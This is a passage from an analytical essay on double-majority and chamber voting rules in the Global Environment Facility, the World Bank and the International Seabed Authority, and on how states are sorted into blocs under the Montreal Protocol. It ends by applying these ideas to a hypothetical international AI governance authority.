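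Because the rule names no blocs, the GEF can also hold a vote without deciding whether each state is mainly a donor or a recipient. Some states are both, and the 40 contributors include Argentina, Bangladesh, Brazil, China and Côte d'Ivoire. China, for example, counts as one of 186 states in the first count and is weighted by its payments in the second. If a recipient becomes richer and pays more, its weight in the second count rises automatically.

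But the protection depends on contributions staying unequal. If a few rich developing countries supplied more than 40 percent of the money, they could block decisions that every traditional donor supported. If the traditional donors' share fell to 40 percent or less, they could no longer block decisions by themselves. Requiring a separate majority in each group would continue to protect both groups as long as their membership stayed the same.

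### The compromise of 1994

The GEF began in 1991 as a three-year pilot programme at the World Bank, after France and Germany offered money for it. The donors were in charge of the pilot. Twenty-one states joined at first, each contributing at least 4 million SDRs (Marcoux, Peeters and Tierney 2011, *Principles or Principals?*). The World Bank managed the fund and shared the project work with the UN Development Programme and the UN Environment Programme.

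Donors to the Global Environment Facility were mainly interested in global problems such as climate change and the loss of species, and they wanted the World Bank to run the projects. Developing countries were more interested in local problems such as dirty water and soil erosion, and they preferred the UN agencies, where they had more influence.

Developing countries had more bargaining power than they usually did on financial questions. *Enhancing the Voice of Developing Countries in the World Bank* (Jakobeit 2004) explained that donors could not protect forests and species in developing countries without those countries' cooperation. The UN conventions on climate change and biodiversity, signed in 1992, gave developing countries further leverage, because the conventions' members accepted the GEF as their funding channel only provisionally and made a permanent role conditional on reform.

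The negotiations ran from autumn 1992 to March 1994. Developing countries wanted equal votes, as in the UN, and donors wanted weighted votes, as at the World Bank. The double majority combined the two, and the Multilateral Fund's voting rule was a recent precedent. Representatives of 73 states accepted the new charter in Geneva, and the GEF became a separate institution with the World Bank as its trustee.

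Marcoux and colleagues tested whether this transfer of formal power changed where the money went. They expected developing countries to get more of the local environmental aid they preferred, more recipients to gain access to grants, and the World Bank to lose projects to other agencies. In an early draft of their study, they did not find the large changes they expected. More agencies began to run GEF projects, but only about a decade after the reform, and the World Bank kept a large role.

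The World Bank's share of the funding that the GEF approved has since fallen from 57 percent in the pilot phase to 7 percent in the 2022–2026 round, according to the GEF. Developing countries wanted this change, but the voting rule may not have caused it, since many other things changed over those three decades and the Council had never taken a formal vote by 2013. The rule's weak early effect is also to be expected, because the 1994 rule enabled developing countries to stop projects they disliked, but they still could not approve projects that the large donors opposed.

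### What the Council's vote does not decide

The Council approves projects, sets operating policies, appoints the chief executive and adopts the administrative budget. But it has no power over how much each donor pays. Donors negotiate this separately every four years, as the GEF (2025) described in a paper on its ninth funding round. They usually start from their shares of the previous round, and each then decides what it can afford. A state had to contribute at least 4.5 million SDRs to take part in the 2025–2026 talks as a donor.

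Before pledging any money in these talks, donors also negotiate the GEF's priorities for the next four years. Recipients take part in the wider process, and the Council must approve the final package, so 75 states could in principle reject it. But they would be rejecting the money along with the priorities. This gives large donors influence over policy that does not depend on their votes in the Council.

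Developing countries have a separate source of influence through the environmental conventions, of which the GEF now serves six. When the GEF funds work under a convention, its Council must follow the policies, priorities and eligibility criteria chosen by the convention's members. Most of those members are developing countries, and donors get no extra votes there for contributing more. The Council turns this guidance into specific rules and selects the projects. The double majority therefore applies mainly to these decisions, since donors choose how much to give and the conventions' members choose what the money is for.

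Four Council members can also change the default outcome for an individual project. After the Council approves a programme of work, the chief executive normally endorses each detailed project without another Council decision. But under the GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023), any four Council members who believe that a project breaks the GEF's rules can bring it back to the Council. The project can then proceed only if the Council finds that it complies. The four members cannot defeat the project themselves, but once they bring it back, 75 states, or donors with more than 40 percent of contributions, could defeat it by withholding their support.

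A double majority is not enough to amend the charter. The Assembly must approve any amendment by consensus, and the World Bank and the two UN agencies must then adopt it under their own procedures. A state that dislikes the 60 percent thresholds therefore has little prospect of changing them, even if most members and the donors of most of the money agree with it.

### Germany's proposal for the World Bank

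In 2003 the German development ministry proposed a double majority for some decisions of the World Bank itself and commissioned Jakobeit's paper to work out the details. At the time, 35 industrialised countries had about 60 percent of the Bank's votes, and most decisions needed only a simple majority of votes. Germany also wanted to restore basic votes to their original share of the total, but that alone would have raised the developing countries' share only from 40 to 43 percent, so the industrialised countries could still have outvoted them.

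Under the German plan, a decision would have needed both a majority of the Bank's weighted votes and a majority of developing countries. Germany presented this as the GEF's system, but it was closer to the Montreal Protocol's, because one of the two majorities would have been counted only among a named bloc, the developing countries. Jakobeit proposed using the double majority for loans, programmes and general staffing policy, such as recruitment requirements and pay. Financial and strategic decisions would have stayed under the existing rules, so that the Bank could keep its top credit rating and continue to borrow cheaply.

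Jakobeit argued that the Bank could not reduce poverty without the commitment of the countries that borrow from it, and that borrowers were unlikely to feel committed to decisions they could not block. The Bank's board usually decided by consensus, but he thought requiring a second majority would make the chair take borrowers' objections more seriously even when no vote was held. He also noted that regional development banks already required special majorities of their regional members for some decisions and had kept their good credit.

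Borrowers may not have used this power to block loans. Jakobeit himself observed that board members from developing countries often wanted mainly to get their own projects approved, and did not welcome scrutiny from their peers. They would have had more use for a right to block staffing policies, or programmes with conditions that many borrowers disliked.

The legal obstacle was the Bank's founding treaty, its Articles of Agreement. Amending them required the support of three fifths of the members, with 85 percent of the votes. The United States had 16.4 percent, so it could block an amendment by itself. This rule was already a double majority, but it protected the largest shareholder much more than the borrowers.

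A second problem was that eight of the board's 24 directors represented both industrialised countries and developing or formerly communist ones. Canada's director, for example, also represented Jamaica and Guyana. The Articles required each director to cast all of a constituency's votes together, whereas a GEF Council member can split them. Jakobeit suggested that these eight directors cast one vote in each group. A proposal would then have needed at least seven of the 13 votes on the industrialised side and ten of the 19 on the other. Each of the eight directors, including those a rich country had appointed, would have had to speak for both sides of the same dispute.

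Jakobeit recommended that the shareholders agree to a two-year trial, which would avoid an immediate amendment to the Articles. Because the Articles would have remained in force, the trial would have worked only if the majority chose to respect results it could legally override. He described the early reaction to the German idea as mixed and rather lukewarm, and there is no sign that the Bank ever held the trial. In 2008 and 2010, the Bank's members agreed to reforms that gave developing countries a larger share of the weighted votes but did not add a second count.

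## Chambers that can block: the International Seabed Authority Council

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. In the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, states declared the minerals there the common heritage of humankind, and every party to the Convention belongs to the Authority. The GEF's voting rule protects donors and recipients without naming them, whereas the Authority's Council has four named chambers. A majority in any one chamber can block most decisions, even though three of the chambers have only four members each.

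The best-known deposits are polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Nobody has yet mined them commercially. To explore for or mine them, a company needs a sponsoring state and a contract with the Authority. Its application is called a plan of work. The Legal and Technical Commission, a body of 41 experts, reviews each plan, and the Council of 36 states decides on it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026).

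### Thirty-six seats and four chambers

The Council's chambers come from a 1994 treaty that revised the seabed part of the Convention. Under that treaty, the Assembly of all members fills the Council's seats from five groups (Centre for International Law, *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*, 1994).

| Group | Seats | Who qualifies | Chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 4 | States with more than 2 percent of world consumption or net imports of the minerals | Their own |
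| Investors | 4 | Four of the eight states with the largest investments in seabed mining | Their own |
| Exporters | 4 | Major net exporters of the same minerals, including at least two developing states whose economies depend on them | Their own |
| Special interests | 6 | Developing states, such as those that are populous, landlocked, islands or among the least developed | Developing states |
| Geographical balance | 18 | Any member, with at least one from each of five regions | Developing states for developing members, none for developed members |

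The consumers and exporters resemble the two sides of the old commodity agreements. The investors are a newer kind of bloc: states that have paid for exploration, or whose companies have paid for it. Membership in these three groups depends on a state's stake in the minerals, not its wealth, so a chamber can contain both developed and developing states. A state that qualifies for several groups can represent only one.

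The size of the developing states' chamber depends on how many of the 18 geographical seats they win. If they won 14, those members and the six special-interest members would form a chamber of 20. The developed states holding the other four geographical seats would vote in the Council but have no chamber.

### Two thirds in favour and no chamber opposed

The Council must first seek consensus. If all efforts fail, it can settle procedural questions by a simple majority. A substantive decision needs two thirds of the members present and voting, and it fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it.

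If all 36 members vote, a proposal needs 24 votes, so any 13 members can block it. Three of the four investors can also block it, even if the other 33 members support it, and so can three consumers or three exporters. In the example, 11 of the 20 members of the developing states' chamber could block a proposal.

Developing states gain much less from their chamber than developed states gain from the small ones. In the example, developing states have 20 votes in their chamber and at least two more among the exporters, far more than the 13 needed to block a proposal. Their chamber only lowers that number to 11. If two more developing states held seats as consumers or investors, as China and India might, developing states would have 24 votes and could pass any proposal by themselves under a plain two-thirds rule.

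The four developed states without a chamber are the least protected. Even if all four oppose a proposal, they need nine other members to reach the 13 votes that block it, whereas three investors can block it alone.

The Montreal Protocol requires a majority of each bloc to support an adjustment. The Seabed Council requires only that no chamber has a majority against a decision. If two investors support a proposal and two oppose it, the proposal can still pass, though it would fail under a Montreal-style rule.

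The treaty is unclear about whether blocking a proposal takes a majority of all the members of a chamber or only of those who vote. If two investors oppose a proposal, one supports it and one abstains, the opponents are a majority of the investors who voted but only half of the chamber. The two-thirds test counts members "present and voting", but the clause about opposition in a chamber lacks those words.

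The Council's most important decision is the adoption of mining regulations, which requires consensus. Any one of the 36 members can therefore block the regulations, whichever chamber it belongs to. The Council also needs consensus for measures to protect developing countries that mine the same minerals on land.

A majority also cannot get around the chambers by taking a proposal to the Assembly, where every member has one vote and two thirds are enough. The Assembly must base its decisions on the Council's recommendations for all budgetary matters and any other matter that also falls to the Council. If the Assembly does not accept a recommendation, it can only return it to the Council. Three investors who block a proposal in the Council therefore keep it out of the Assembly too.

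### The objections of developed countries

The 1982 Convention had already divided the 36 seats among the same five groups, but it gave none of them a separate vote. Some substantive decisions needed two thirds of the votes, others three quarters, and a few consensus. Under the three-quarters rule, a proposal needed 27 votes if all 36 members voted, so ten states could block it. The four investors and four consumers together would have been two votes short of blocking a proposal.

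Developed countries objected to this and to much else in the seabed part of the Convention. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin notes that the 1994 Agreement was a response to their objections. The most prominent objector was the United States, which has still not joined. The UN Secretary-General held informal talks on the disputed points from 1990 to 1994. In the preamble to the Agreement, the parties mentioned the spread of "market-oriented approaches" and their wish for universal participation in the Convention.

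The chambers were one of several concessions. The 1982 Convention had obliged its parties to finance a mine for the Enterprise, a mining business that the Authority was to run. It had also required contractors to share technology and limited production from the seabed. The 1994 Agreement removed these provisions. States could now buy mining technology on the open market or obtain it through joint ventures. If that failed, the Authority could only ask contractors and their sponsors to help.

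The negotiators also made sure the Agreement could not take effect without the states it was meant to attract. It needed the consent of 40 states. At least seven had to come from a list of early investors in seabed mining, and at least five of those had to be developed states. This was also a double count, and the Agreement met it in 1996.

Two states also have a right to seats among the consumers if they want them: the largest economy in Eastern Europe, and the United States, which qualifies because it had the world's largest economy when the Convention took effect in November 1994. If the United States joined, it would need the support of two other consumers to block an ordinary decision.

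### The reversed vote

The Agreement reverses the ordinary rule for plans of work. Once the Commission recommends a plan, the Council must approve it unless two thirds of the members voting, including a majority of those voting in every chamber, reject it. If the Council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

The table compares the two rules when all 36 members vote and the developing states' chamber has 20 members.

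| | Ordinary decision of substance | Rejection of a recommended plan of work |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed in the Council | 24 | 24 |
| Condition in each chamber | No majority against | A majority in favour |
| Fewest members of any kind that can prevent it | 13 | 13 |
| Fewest in a four-seat chamber that can prevent it | 3 | 2 |
| Fewest in the developing states' chamber that can prevent it | 11 | 10 |
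| Result if the Council does nothing | No decision | The plan is approved |

Two members of a four-seat chamber can therefore save a plan that the other 34 members want to reject. Two are enough, instead of three, because the chamber has an even number of seats and a tie favours the plan. If each small chamber had five seats, it would take three members either to block an ordinary decision or to save a plan.

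The reversal also changes which states the chambers protect. Exporters that mine these metals on land could lose income to seabed mines. Under the ordinary rule, three of them can block a decision that threatens this income. But rejecting a plan of work also requires majorities among the consumers, the investors and the developing states, so two investors who want the mine can defeat all four exporters.

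The 1982 Convention already had a version of this rule. If the Commission recommended a plan and a Council member still objected after conciliation, the plan stood unless the Council rejected it by consensus. States that had applied or had sponsored the applicant were excluded from that consensus, but any other member could save the plan. The 1994 Agreement made rejection somewhat easier, because one friendly state alone can no longer save a plan when every member votes. But it also stopped excluding sponsors, so an applicant's sponsor that sits in a small chamber can now cast one of the two votes needed to block rejection.

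Much of the power over plans of work therefore lies with the Commission, which decides by a simple majority of members voting. If all 41 vote, 21 experts can recommend a plan, and two states can then secure its approval in the Council. The Commission does sometimes vote. In February 2015, after its members could not reach consensus on procedures for extending exploration contracts, they adopted a recommendation with nine votes in favour (International Seabed Authority, 2015).

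The Council elects the Commission. If it has to vote, the ordinary rule applies, so three members of a small chamber can block a candidate.

If the Commission recommends rejecting a plan, or makes no recommendation, the Council uses the ordinary rule. The plan then needs 24 votes to pass, and three opponents in a small chamber can block it. The applicant can challenge a rejection through the Convention's dispute settlement system.

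### Two abstentions in a chamber of four

The Pew Charitable Trusts (2023), an American charity that attends Council meetings as an observer, warned the Council in a briefing note that two members of a four-seat chamber could prevent the rejection of a plan by "abstaining or voting against". Two votes against would prevent it, but two abstentions would not.

The reversed vote requires a majority of members "present and voting" in each chamber. Under Rule 57 of the Council's rules of procedure, published by the International Seabed Authority (1996), this phrase covers only members who vote for or against, not those who abstain. If two investors abstain and the other two vote to reject a plan, the investors' chamber rejects it by two votes to none.

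| Votes to reject the plan | Votes against rejecting it | Abstentions | Majority for rejection in the chamber? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | Unclear |

Abstentions can still help a plan's supporters. When two members abstain, a single vote against rejection is enough for a tie. Absences have the same effect, so Pew was right that one opposing vote might be enough to prevent rejection at a poorly attended meeting. If a whole chamber abstains, it is hard to see how rejection could win the majority it needs there.

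Two abstentions would save a plan only if the rule required a majority of all the members of a chamber, voting or not, as the GEF's rule does. The Council could not easily adopt the GEF's method. It could amend its rules of procedure by a simple majority, but the words "present and voting" are also in the 1994 Agreement.

### Fair access for qualified applicants

The drafters of the 1994 Agreement intended the reversed vote to protect applicants from political refusals. Pew quotes an information note from the Secretary-General's consultations in June 1992, which recorded general agreement that the purpose of a special procedure was to stop the Council from denying access to applicants whom the Commission had found qualified under the Authority's rules. In the October 1991 consultations, participants had stressed that companies needed to feel confident they would be treated fairly and objectively.

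This is a reasonable aim, because a company has to spend a great deal on exploration before it can mine. If the ordinary rule applied, three states in one chamber could block its plan because they had quarrelled with its sponsor or wanted to protect a competitor. Under the reversed vote, the Council influences decisions earlier, when it adopts the rules by consensus. The Commission then checks each application against those rules, and the Council can overturn the result only if states with very different interests agree.

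Pew objected that this division of work fails if the Council has not adopted mining rules. The Commission would then have to invent the criteria as well as apply them, and its recommendation would in practice bind the Council it is supposed to advise. The Convention also requires the Commission to judge plans on grounds that refer repeatedly to the Authority's rules, which it could not do if there were none.

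The objection is stronger on the purpose of the reversed vote than on its wording. The relevant paragraph covers any plan of work that the Commission recommends, with no exception for periods without rules. The drafters also foresaw that a company might apply to mine before the rules were ready, and wrote a separate provision for that case.

### Nauru and the two-year rule

This provision, the two-year rule, lets a state whose company intends to apply to mine ask the Council to finish the mining rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline while an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the applicant's plan. It would judge the plan by the Convention, any rules it had provisionally adopted and the principle of equal treatment for contractors. Without a deadline like this, a single state could prevent mining indefinitely by refusing to join a consensus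 on the rules.

Nauru, a Pacific island state, invoked the two-year rule on 25 June 2021 for Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The two years ran from 9 July 2021 to 9 July 2023, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Co-Facilitators’ Briefing Note to the Council on the informal intersessional dialogue*. By early 2023, it was clear that the Council would not finish in time.

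Opponents of mining without rules had good reason to worry about the reversed vote. If the Commission recommended a plan from NORI, two states in a small chamber could secure its approval. Without a recommendation, three states in a small chamber, or any 13 members, could stop it. The dispute over what the Commission should do was therefore largely about which voting rule would apply.

Germany and the Netherlands proposed that the Council instruct the Commission to report on such an application without making a recommendation. Pew reported that Brazil, Canada, Chile and France were among those that supported this or similar ideas, while Australia, China, Japan, Nauru and Norway were among those with concerns. Critics thought that the Council had no right to stop the Commission from doing its job, and that expert advice would be even more valuable when no rules were in place.

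Members broadly agreed that the two-year rule would not oblige the Council to approve a plan automatically, but they disagreed about whether the Council could postpone its decision. Some thought it could extend the 60-day period or defer the matter until the rules were ready. Others found no legal basis for postponement and pointed out that the Convention requires the Authority to take up proposed plans every four months. A few suggested that the Council could finish drafting the rules but delay adopting them, in which case the two-year rule would no longer apply.

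A recommended plan takes effect if the Council does nothing within 60 days, so it matters who can extend that deadline. If an extension is a question of procedure, 19 of the 36 members could keep putting off approval. If it is a question of substance, three investors could block the extension, and the plan would take effect.

The Council adopted a compromise by consensus on 31 March 2023. In the decision's preamble, members took the view that commercial mining "should not be carried out" without rules (International Seabed Authority, 2023). They also emphasised that the Commission need not recommend either approval or disapproval. They agreed that the Council must consider a pending plan but can decide whether to approve it provisionally.

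The compromise made it less likely, but not impossible, that a mine would go ahead without rules. The Council did not order the Commission to withhold a recommendation, and it left open what instructions it could give and what majority it would need to reject a plan. If the Commission recommended a plan anyway, the plan's supporters could still invoke the reversed vote. The Council could try to prevent this by issuing a directive to the Commission, but that would probably be a decision of substance, which three investors could block.

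No application has tested these arguments. By July 2026, NORI had not applied to the Authority for permission to mine, and a sister company was seeking permits from the United States government instead, according to the environmental news site Mongabay.

### The extension of July 2026

NORI wanted to keep its exploration contract with the Authority, which gave it exclusive rights to explore parts of the Pacific seabed. The 15-year contract began on 22 July 2011. On 19 January 2026, three days before the deadline, NORI applied for a five-year extension.

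The 1994 Agreement requires the Authority to extend an exploration contract if the contractor has made efforts in good faith but, for reasons beyond its control, could not finish preparing to mine, or if economic conditions do not yet justify mining. The Commission asked NORI for more information and then recommended the extension on 10 July. It concluded that NORI had acted in good faith and that reasons beyond NORI's control had prevented it from finishing, but the International Seabed Authority's *Application for extension of the contract for exploration for polymetallic nodules* (2026) does not explain what those reasons were.

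The lack of mining rules may have been one of these reasons. The Commission's chair told the Council that many contractors were spending much less than planned, and that they said this was because there was no framework for mining. If that counts as a reason beyond their control, the Council's failure to agree on rules helps contractors keep their exploration rights for longer.

The reversed vote applied to NORI's extension because the Council considers the Commission's recommendations on extensions under the same paragraph of the 1994 Agreement as those on new plans of work (International Seabed Authority, 2015). Of the 36 Council members, 33 attended the July session. If all 33 had voted, rejection would have needed 22 votes and a majority in each of the four chambers.

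On 20 July the Council approved the extension with effect from 22 July (International Seabed Authority, 2026). It considered NORI's application alongside two others, from a German federal institute and a Chinese association, and adopted identical decisions on all three. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported no vote on any of them, and no state calling for NORI's application to be rejected.

Several states had reservations. The Authority was investigating whether NORI had complied with its contract, because its sister company planned to mine the same areas under American law. France, Germany, Spain and others insisted that the extension should not limit what the Authority could do after the inquiry. Brazil said that approval implied no judgement about compliance. Costa Rica and Chile wanted the Authority to consider a contractor's record when deciding on extensions. Greenpeace, attending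 as an observer, questioned whether NORI had acted in good faith, because the American applications drew on data from its exploration.

The chambers had no direct effect, since nobody counted votes. They may have discouraged opposition, because a state that wanted to reject the extension would have needed a majority in every chamber, and two members of the consumer, investor or exporter chamber could have blocked the rejection. Waiting would not have helped opponents much, because the extension would have been approved by default 60 days after the Commission's recommendation. That deadline fell in early September, though, after the old contract had expired.

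But there are simpler explanations for the result. The Agreement requires an extension if the contractor passes the test, and the Commission had found that NORI did. Many delegations wanted to keep the extension separate from the inquiry, and the Authority had promised a tribunal hearing NORI's complaint that it would do so, according to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026). Germany, one of the states with reservations, was also waiting for its own institute's extension.

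Extensions are also fairly routine. The Council considered seven at one meeting in December 2021, according to a document on the website of the Bangladesh Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Ocean Mining Intel's *ISA Legal and Technical Commission Concludes First Part of 31st Session* reports that the Commission sent the Council recommendations on six others earlier in 2026. No state was reported as calling for rejection of NORI's extension, so it would probably have passed under the ordinary rule too.

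### The unfinished mining code

Between 2000 and 2012 the Authority adopted regulations on exploration for three types of deposit, but it still has none for commercial mining. It has worked on mining regulations since 2014 and has repeatedly missed its own deadlines. In July 2026 the Council negotiated over the third version of a consolidated draft. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported progress on test mining, regional environmental plans and measures to prevent monopolies.

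Members have not settled some of the hardest questions, including how to share the income from mining and whether the detailed technical standards must be ready at the same time as the code. They also disagree about whether the code should cover only nodules or also the deposits on underwater mountains and around hydrothermal vents. The Authority had given assurances that it would finish by the end of 2026, but Pradeep Singh of the Oceano Azul Foundation, a marine conservation group, told Mongabay that the code would not be adopted that year. The Council considered an extra meeting in October but decided to resume negotiations in March 2027.

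By the end of July 2026, 46 countries supported a moratorium or precautionary pause on deep-sea mining. Those with seats on the Council can block the mining code without controlling a chamber. But blocking the code might not prevent mining. If a company applied without a code in place and the Commission recommended its plan, the company could argue that the reversed vote applied and that two friendly states in a small chamber were enough to secure approval. Opponents of mining therefore take a risk if they delay the code indefinitely, and some may do better by agreeing to strict rules before anyone applies.

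## Deciding which states belong to which bloc

A separate majority protects a state only if most of its bloc wants roughly what it wants, so the protection depends on how an organisation sorts its members. South Korea has the later deadlines of a developing country under the Montreal Protocol, but it contributes to the GEF as a donor and represents investors in seabed mining on the Seabed Authority's Council.

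### A status that outlasts its test

Under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, a developing country could become an Article 5 party only if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the original CFCs and halons. It could meet this limit on the day the treaty took effect for it, or at any later time until 1 January 1999. Reopening the consumption test now would exclude almost no developing countries, because they have since stopped using these chemicals.

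The status therefore depends on the term "developing country", which the Protocol does not define. The parties drew up a list at their first meeting, in 1989. In 1992 they noted a working group's advice to consider future applications case by case, without adopting criteria, according to UNEP's *Report of the Thirty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2023). A country that grows rich keeps its status unless it asks to give that status up or the other parties remove it.

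Several rich countries have kept developing-country status. A 2014 list reproduced by FindLaw (2025) includes Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, as well as China. Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, which are far poorer, are in the developed-country bloc with Japan and the United States. In 2023 the two joined Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan in maintaining that contributions to the Multilateral Fund were voluntary, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–27 October 2023* (2023). If the parties voted on the size of the fund, Tajikistan's vote would count toward the majority that protects donors, and Qatar's toward the majority that protects recipients.

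In the full meeting this hardly matters, since Qatar has one of 147 votes. It matters more on the fund's Executive Committee, where four of the seven Article 5 members can block a decision. Kuwait held one of those seats in 2024 and holds one again in 2026.

The United States has tried to have China reclassified. When the U.S. Senate consented to the Kigali Amendment in 2022, it declared that China was not a developing country and required the Secretary of State to propose changing the 1989 list. The United States brought the proposal to the parties' meeting in Nairobi in October 2023, where its delegate pointed out that China had become the world's second-largest economy and the largest producer and consumer of the controlled chemicals. China replied that developed countries bore the main historical responsibility for the damage, and that no party had ever sought to change another's status.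 Some of China's supporters feared that other developing countries would be reclassified next.

The delegates argued mostly about whether the item could be on the agenda, and left it in square brackets pending informal talks. After a later meeting in Thailand, CEI, an American free-market campaign group, complained in *No more taxpayer dollars for environmental treaties* that asking alone had not worked, and urged Congress to withhold money until China's status changed.

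Moving China into the bloc of developed and other non-Article 5 parties would barely have affected the voting. That bloc would have grown from 50 votes to 51, and the number needed to block an adjustment would have risen from 25 to 26. But China would have lost its later deadlines and its right to money from the fund, and would have had to start paying into it. Because a state's votes, deadlines and funding all depend on the same status, it will try to keep that status for the money even if it cares little about the votes.

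If China, South Korea, Singapore and the six Gulf monarchies all moved to the smaller bloc, it would have 59 votes, and blocking an adjustment would take 30. The European Union's 27 members can now block one by themselves, but they would then need three allies.

### Two schedules inside one bloc

In the Kigali Amendment, the parties dealt with differences among developing countries by giving them two schedules for reducing HFCs.

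| Share of baseline allowed | Earlier schedule | Later schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 2024–2028 | 2028–2031 |
| 90 percent | 2029–2034 | 2032–2036 |
| 80 percent | None | 2037–2041 |
| 70 percent | 2035–2039 | 2042–2046 |
| 50 percent | 2040–2044 | None |
| Final limit | 20 percent from 2045 | 15 percent from 2047 |

During the negotiations, Down To Earth's *Countries close to agreeing on a dual baseline for HFC phase down* reported that China would lead the group with the earlier baseline. Most developing countries, including China and South Korea, eventually took the earlier schedule, while India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the six Gulf monarchies took the later one. The parties also divided the developed bloc, giving Russia and four other former Soviet states a slower start.

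None of this changed the voting blocs. The Article 5 parties still count as one bloc when they vote, and both of their schedules can be adjusted under Article 2(9), so other parties could outvote the ten states on the later schedule and change it even if all ten objected. Subdividing a bloc this way gives its members different obligations without creating another veto, but a subgroup still has to trust the rest of the bloc.

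The baselines also show what can go wrong when a state's treatment depends on a measurement. For the earlier group, the baseline is average HFC consumption in 2020 to 2022 plus 65 percent of the HCFC baseline. The later group has the same formula but uses HFC consumption in 2024 to 2026. The parties chose these years in 2016, so every government knew in advance that using more HFCs in those years would give it a larger allowance. The pandemic then reduced consumption in some countries during the earlier period, and in 2023 the parties had to adopt a decision on the resulting low baselines.

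### Constituencies that states form themselves

At the GEF, states largely sort themselves into constituencies. Recipients in each region consult one another to form groups, considering factors such as shared environmental concerns. Non-recipients also form groups by consulting one another, based mainly on how much each contributes. China has its own constituency.

A state has little reason to fight over which constituency it joins, because constituencies don't affect the formal vote. This is true even of a state like China, which is both a recipient and a donor. A rich Gulf state that shared a constituency with poorer neighbours might have less say over who represented it, but it would keep its own vote.

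Self-sorting would be riskier if each group needed its own majority, because a state could join the bloc where its vote would most hurt its opponents. For example, a country with a large AI industry might call itself a laggard and help defeat proposals that most of the real laggards wanted.

### Published lists at the Seabed Authority

The Seabed Authority publishes figures showing which states qualify for its economic groups. The *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) requires the Assembly to establish lists of eligible states before each Council election. In the latest draft lists (International Seabed Authority, 2026), China accounts for 50.6 percent of world consumption of cobalt, copper, manganese and nickel by value from 2020 to 2024, and South Korea for 2.7 percent. Mexico's consumption exceeded the 2 percent qualifying threshold by about $530 million over the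 five years, in a market of $1.4 trillion.

The result depends heavily on how the Secretariat applies the threshold. Only eight members of the Authority pass if the four metals are added together. But the Secretariat also looks at each metal separately, and the International Seabed Authority's *Election to Fill Vacancies in the Council* (2026) lists 28 potential consumers. They include Namibia and Zambia, apparently because world trade in cobalt products is small and both countries import large shares of it.

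The exporters' list has similar oddities. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mined 71 percent of the world's cobalt, worth almost $28 billion, but very little cobalt crosses borders as ore. Italy exported only about $15 million of cobalt ore over five years, yet this was 21 percent of the world's exports of it, and Italy is on the list of potential exporters.

Many states qualify for more than one group. China and India each qualify as consumers, investors, exporters and developing states with special interests. Each group nominates exactly as many candidates as it has seats, so the groups settle most of the election before the Assembly votes, as happened with the three small chambers in 2026.

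| Chamber | Members in 2026 | Members also eligible for another small chamber |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | China, Italy, Japan, Russia | All four, as investors |
| Investors | France, Germany, India, South Korea | All four, as consumers |
| Exporters | Australia, Canada, Chile, South Africa | Australia and Canada, as consumers; Canada also as an investor |

Judging by the lists, the members of the consumer and investor chambers could sit in either one. Bräuninger thought chambers worked best when their interests clearly differed, and the interests of these two hardly differ. Each state may join only one group, so no state votes twice, but similar states can still fill two chambers. Industrial countries that both buy metals and invest in mining therefore have two ways to block a decision.

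The investors' list is also old. In 1995 a group of 18 states agreed on the eight largest investors, from which the chamber's four members must come. South Korea was not one of the eight, but it now holds an investor's seat, to which the International Seabed Authority (2026) has re-elected it until 2030. The Secretary-General asks the states on the list for new figures before each election. Only three had replied by June 2026, so the Secretariat again left the 1995 list of 18 unchanged.

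As a result, the Netherlands is due to hold an investor's seat in 2028 and 2029 under agreements with France and Germany, although it has no contract with the Authority and sponsors no contractor. Nauru, which sponsors one of the most active contractors, is not on the list. Its absence may be defensible, since the money behind its contractor is largely foreign, but it shows that the state legally responsible for a mine can differ from the state whose companies pay for it.

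The Authority treats the Gulf states less consistently than the Protocol does. Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar are on its list of geographically disadvantaged developing states. Saudi Arabia is a member but is listed only in its regional group, and the United Arab Emirates is not listed among the members. South Korea is not on the lists of developing states.

Singapore is on the lists of developing states and holds one of the Council's seats for geographical balance. Counting Singapore, the developing states' chamber has 20 members in 2026, and developing states hold 24 of the Council's 36 seats, exactly two thirds. Without Singapore, they would be one vote short of passing a proposal on their own under a plain two-thirds rule.

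### China leads, and most rich states do not

The distinction between developed and developing countries fits AI badly. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, use "Global Majority" for countries outside the West that have experienced economic marginalisation. They find that the computing resources, data and expertise needed for AI are concentrated in Western countries, particularly the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, with China as an exception. China therefore belongs to both their Global Majority and the small group of leading AI nations.

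Suppose an AI authority copied the Montreal Protocol's blocs and proposed a tax on the computing power of frontier developers, with the proceeds shared among all members. China would have one vote in a developing bloc of 147 states, most of which would gain from the tax. The United States would have one vote in a developed bloc of 50, most of which would also gain because, like Austria and New Zealand, they are rich but have no frontier developer. The tax could therefore win a majority in both blocs even if China and the United States, whose developers would pay most of it, voted against it.

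The rule would have worked as written, but it would have protected rich states from poor ones when the dispute was between AI developers and everyone else. To protect both sides of that dispute, the authority would have to group its members by whether they develop AI.

### What makes a state AI-leading

In an AI authority, the leading bloc would consist of states that host or control frontier AI development and the computing power for it. This definition doesn't specify what to measure, and each measure would produce a somewhat different bloc.

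| Measure | Who would gain leading status | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power on a state's territory | Hosts of large data centres, including foreign-owned ones | A host may have little control over what its data centres do |
| Computing power owned by a state's companies | Home states of the large cloud companies | Another government can regulate or shut down the data centres |
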